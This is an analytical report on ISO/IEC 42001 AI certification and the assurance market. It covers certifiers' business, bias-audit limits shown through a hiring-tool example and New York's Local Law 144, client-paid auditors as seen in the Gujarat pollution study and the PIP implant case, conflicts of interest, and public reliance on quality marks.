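BSI and the German testing company DEKRA have moved towards notified body status by gaining accreditation for biometric AI systems, for which the AI Act can require assessment by a notified body. The accreditation supports an application, but a member state still has to designate the applicant and notify the Commission. In November 2025 BSI was still under evaluation. For buyers checking whether a company has been designated, NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, is more reliable than a press release about accreditation.

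A lead in biometrics may be worth little at first, because the duties start only in December 2027 and some providers will be able to assess their own systems.

### AI in a £3.4 billion business

Intertek's *2025 Full Year Results Announcement* (2026) gives revenue of £3,432 million and adjusted operating profit of £620 million. Its *2026 Half Year Results Announcement* (2026) gives first-half revenue of £1,771 million and adjusted operating profit of £309.7 million. Both announcements break down growth by five divisions, none of which is AI, and their headline figures don't show revenue from AI² separately.

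On a rough calculation, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates probably bring in only a small share of Intertek's revenue. One per cent of its 2025 revenue is about £34 million. If the average client paid £10,000 a year, a figure assumed for illustration, Intertek would need more than 3,400 certification clients to reach that level. Tests of complex products could bring in more per client, but there are no public figures for those either.

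Intertek's Corporate Assurance division, which includes management system audits, grew by 10.0% on a like-for-like basis in the first half of 2026, twice the rate of the whole group and up from 6.8% in 2025. AI may have contributed, but the growth is weak evidence of demand for AI certificates because the division also sells audits against much older and more widely used standards.

LRQA has been more open about its ambitions. *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification* (FMBusinessDaily, 2025) reports that the company expects £200 million of revenue by 2030 from AI, digital assurance and cybersecurity combined. That would be at least a fifth of LRQA's revenue, which implies a group total of no more than £1 billion, but less than 6% of Intertek's 2025 revenue. The target includes cybersecurity, a much more established business, so we can't tell from it how much LRQA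 expects from AI.

In June 2026, Intertek's board agreed to a takeover by the investment firm EQT that values Intertek's shares at about £9.3 billion, according to EQT's *Recommended Final Cash Offer*. Shareholders approved the deal in August. The European Commission has also cleared it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU watchdog approves major assurance sector deal under simplified merger review* (2 December 2026). Intertek expects the deal to complete in the first quarter of 2027, according to its *Interim Update on Conditions and Scheme Timetable*.

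## Criticisms of AI certification, and the replies

A mark from UKAS or JAS-ANZ helps a buyer choose between certifiers, but the main criticisms of AI certification apply to accredited certifiers as well.

### A sound process and an unfair model

Suppose the recruitment firm has passed its audit with no nonconformities. Before each release, it checks that women's average score on test CVs is no more than 0.2 standard deviations below men's. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The firm chose this limit, wrote it down in advance and has always met it, so an auditor would find little to object to.

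Two employers then use the same release to score equally qualified men and women. Both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. The first employer sets a cut-off that half of the men and about 42% of the women pass, so the women's pass rate is 84% of the men's. The second employer has more applicants and sets a cut-off that 10% of the men and 6.9% of the women pass, so the women's pass rate is 69% of the men's.

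Under the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring practice, a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. The tool would pass it at the first employer and fail it at the second, but the firm's certificate would be valid at both.

In *Code & conduct* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that now sits on the government's assurance consortium, describes the same weakness in laboratory tests. A system may look fair in the laboratory and still discriminate where people use it.

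Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that the firm's impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse, and that employers can be expected to use strict cut-offs. A good assessment would lead the firm to test several cut-offs, and an auditor could object if it had ignored the issue. The firm could also buy a separate bias test from Intertek or BSI. These steps partly answer the criticism, but the firm still decides how large a difference it will accept.

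Testing the product doesn't solve the problem by itself either, as New York City's experience shows. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. Auditors compare selection rates by race and gender. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the US research group Data & Society interviewed auditors and other experts, and could find only about 20 employers in the city that had published an audit. They concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer.

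Much of the failure came from the law's design. It covered only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, so an employer could argue that a person always made the final choice. It put the duty on employers, although vendors build the tools. Auditors also struggled to get data, and an employer that published a bad result could keep using the tool. But the law produced a standard test, and auditors said it led some companies to adopt broader responsible AI practices.

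The New York evidence supports combining the two kinds of check. A bias audit would give the large employer a number that the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lacks, and a working management system would require the recruitment firm to respond to a bad result. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants audits to cover an organisation's processes as well as its technology. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make the users of algorithms accountable.

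### The client pays the certifier

The best evidence on this criticism comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, but the scheme had safeguards that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

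Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random half of these under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, too little to cover proper sampling at most plants.
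- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The new rules cut false readings by 80%. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

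Duflo and colleagues note that clients also choose and pay their auditors for certification to ISO 14001, the environmental standard. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 works the same way. However, the researchers introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

AI certification is also hard to compare with emissions auditing. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but the adequacy of an impact assessment is partly a matter of judgement, so a lenient auditor is harder to catch. Accredited certifiers face outside checks, but when UKAS witnesses an audit, the auditor knows the assessor is there. The Gujarat engineers came unannounced, after the auditor had left. An accreditation body could copy this by re-auditing a random sample of certified companies, and companies could still pay for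 their own certificates.

The study therefore gives good reason to distrust formal safeguards without surprise checks, but we can't infer from it how many AI certificates are undeserved.

The scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) breast implants also involved a certifier paid by its client, but it is better evidence of how little an auditor may learn from a company's procedures. PIP, a French manufacturer, filled implants with a cheap, unapproved gel. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV SÜD and TÜV NORD. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's premises thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants, and estimates put the number of victims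 at 400,000.

The breast implant maker PIP deceived its auditors with extensive false paperwork, and French courts convicted its managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products". An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could make a similar defence if a client's ranking tool proved discriminatory.

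The Court of Justice of the European Union partly supported TÜV Rheinland in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). It held that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules at the time to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through business records, but that they did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

French courts then disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), a court in Versailles cleared the company, while one in Paris held it partly liable from September 2006. A third court, in Aix-en-Provence, ruled that the company should have noticed that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. The court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

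In May 2023 France's highest civil court upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control and vigilance. TÜV Rheinland stresses that the court also quashed all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the cases to Lyon. But the quashed parts that Le Quotidien du Médecin describes had limited the company's liability or rejected women's claims, so quashing them didn't help TÜV Rheinland. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report that under two further rulings from 2024, a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections that could have exposed the defect.

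A similar fraud would be easy in software. The recruitment firm could validate its tool with one language model, switch to a cheaper one in live use and show the auditor the first model's records. An auditor could catch this by comparing the validation report with the supplier's invoices and the live event logs, much as the judges in Aix thought TÜV Rheinland should have compared gel with implants.

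The legal lesson applies less well to AI certification. The EU court found that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use medical devices. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary and has no such purpose in law, so a rejected job applicant would probably find it much harder to sue Intertek.

EU law became stricter after the scandal. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits and to check sampled devices against their technical documentation. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, says the minimum is one unannounced audit every five years.

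In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax these rules. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, notified bodies would make unannounced visits only when they have a specific reason. They could also carry out surveillance audits every two years instead of yearly where no safety problems have come up. The government expects the EU to adopt the changes in the second quarter of 2027. If it does, the recruitment firm could face routine audits more often than some medical-device makers, although a medical-device audit examines the product much more closely.

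### Advice and certificates from the same group

The ban on consultancy and the two-year wait deal fairly well with the danger that Intertek's auditors will approve their own group's advice. New York's law on bias audits was less clear. It said that auditors must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, and companies interpreted this in different ways. Some only helped employers prepare, while others carried out the audit and also advised on how to fix what they found. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended separating these roles and listing certified auditors on a public register. ISO/IEC 42001 certification already separates the roles more clearly than bias auditing does.

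EU medical-device law is a little stricter. It bars a notified body's staff from assessing a company until three years after they stopped working for or advising it.

Gap analyses are the hardest case. If Intertek lists the documents the recruitment firm lacks, it is doing roughly what a stage 1 auditor would do anyway, but if it explains how to write them, it is giving advice. The two services could appear under the same name on an invoice, so an accreditation assessor would need to read the report the client received to tell them apart.

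The rules also do little about commercial dependence. A client may buy security certificates, product tests and training from the same group, and an auditor who refuses the AI certificate puts all that income at risk. Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that this matters. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

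One defence of Intertek is that a software firm of sixty people hardly affects the revenue of such a large group, but the account may matter to the local office that sells to the firm. Certifiers could help buyers judge the risk by disclosing what else each certified client buys from the group.

Some advocates of independent audits have a similar interest. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, took part in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study and has publicised it as showing the need for independent audits. The study does support them, but its main finding was that the first law to require them for commercial hiring tools had failed.

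### Changing models and unsettled standards

Yearly surveillance audits can easily miss a faulty model. If the recruitment firm releases a new model every month and the auditor samples three of the twelve, a single faulty release has a 25% chance of being in the sample. With two visits a year and three releases sampled at each, the chance rises to 50%. By the time the auditor samples the faulty model, it may have been ranking applicants for months. The supplier of the language model may also change it without the firm releasing anything.

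This criticism is more damaging to product tests than to management-system certificates. A bias test of a model released in March is weak evidence about the version released in June. If the auditor has confirmed that the firm tests every release and holds back those that fail, that finding is still relevant in June. The certificate therefore depends heavily on retesting, and an auditor should check that the firm does it. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends auditing a system's behaviour routinely, "if not continuously".

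Medical-device regulators are working on a more precise answer. Under the Commission's proposal, a notified body would sort changes into those a manufacturer can make freely, those it must report and those that need approval first. The UK government is drafting a similar arrangement for software in Great Britain. Intertek and the recruitment firm could voluntarily agree to something similar. For example, a new screen layout would need no notice, while a new language model would require a fresh bias test and a report to Intertek.

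The complaint that standards are unsettled is harder to answer. ISO/IEC 42001 is published and usable, but the field has no agreed tests for bias across different settings. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and still accept quite different limits from two similar firms. DSIT's worry about premature quality marks applies here.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) examines whether training, certification, codes of conduct and professional bodies could make assurance more reliable. One of its conditions, as summarised in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, is that organisations must first create shared definitions and practices if the market is to do this without regulation. Some of that work has started, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls the consortium's first-year projects building blocks for a future certification scheme for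 professionals. Such a scheme could make auditors more consistent, but it would not set a pass mark for bias.

### Quality marks as shortcuts

DSIT's focus groups suggest that people would rarely look into the details behind a certificate. In Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), participants compared AI certification with familiar marks such as the British Lion on eggs. Most were satisfied with knowing that a product was certified and didn't want further detail. They cared more about who had issued the certificate than about what type it was.

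Most participants also struggled to see how technology could produce unfair outcomes in job applications. People who don't know that a ranking tool can be biased are unlikely to ask whether its certificate covers bias.

The same research gives certifiers a partial defence, because participants didn't simply trust certification. Many of the less digitally confident participants said they wouldn't trust a self-driving vehicle even if it were certified. Of the three descriptions tested, participants least liked "an AI product developed by a certified AI company", which is the closest to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Their reasoning was partly mistaken, because they assumed that the company would be checking itself, but they were right to see this as weaker than a certificate for the product. With only 35 participants, the study is better evidence of how people reason than of how many would be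 misled.

Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem* describes a survey that mixed ten real trust marks with three invented ones, and reports that one in three people mistook the invented ones for real. Amtivo sells certification, so it benefits if buyers worry about fake marks.

Even an official-looking method can be unsound. Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit research group. The tools included guidance, questionnaires and software from governments and international organisations. More than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that academic research had found problematic for judging AI systems. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* says the review covered 18 tools, so the percentage probably means seven of them.

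The 38% figure can't be read as the share of AI certificates that rest on bad measurements. The sample was small and made up of tools, not certificates, and a tool counted even if it only mentioned one of the measures. But the recruitment firm could easily take a flawed fairness measure from a government toolkit and apply it consistently. An auditor who checked only whether it had followed its own procedure would probably pass the firm.

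Certifiers can fairly say that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are mainly for business customers, who can read the scope and ask for test results. The ban on putting the certification mark on products also helps keep it away from consumers. But the large employer in the example uses the certificate as a shortcut when it excludes every supplier without one and asks the others nothing more. Certifiers could make this mistake less likely by stating on each certificate, in plain English, whether the auditors tested the product. For audits required by law, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a public register that lay readers can understand and a way for people to challenge the results.
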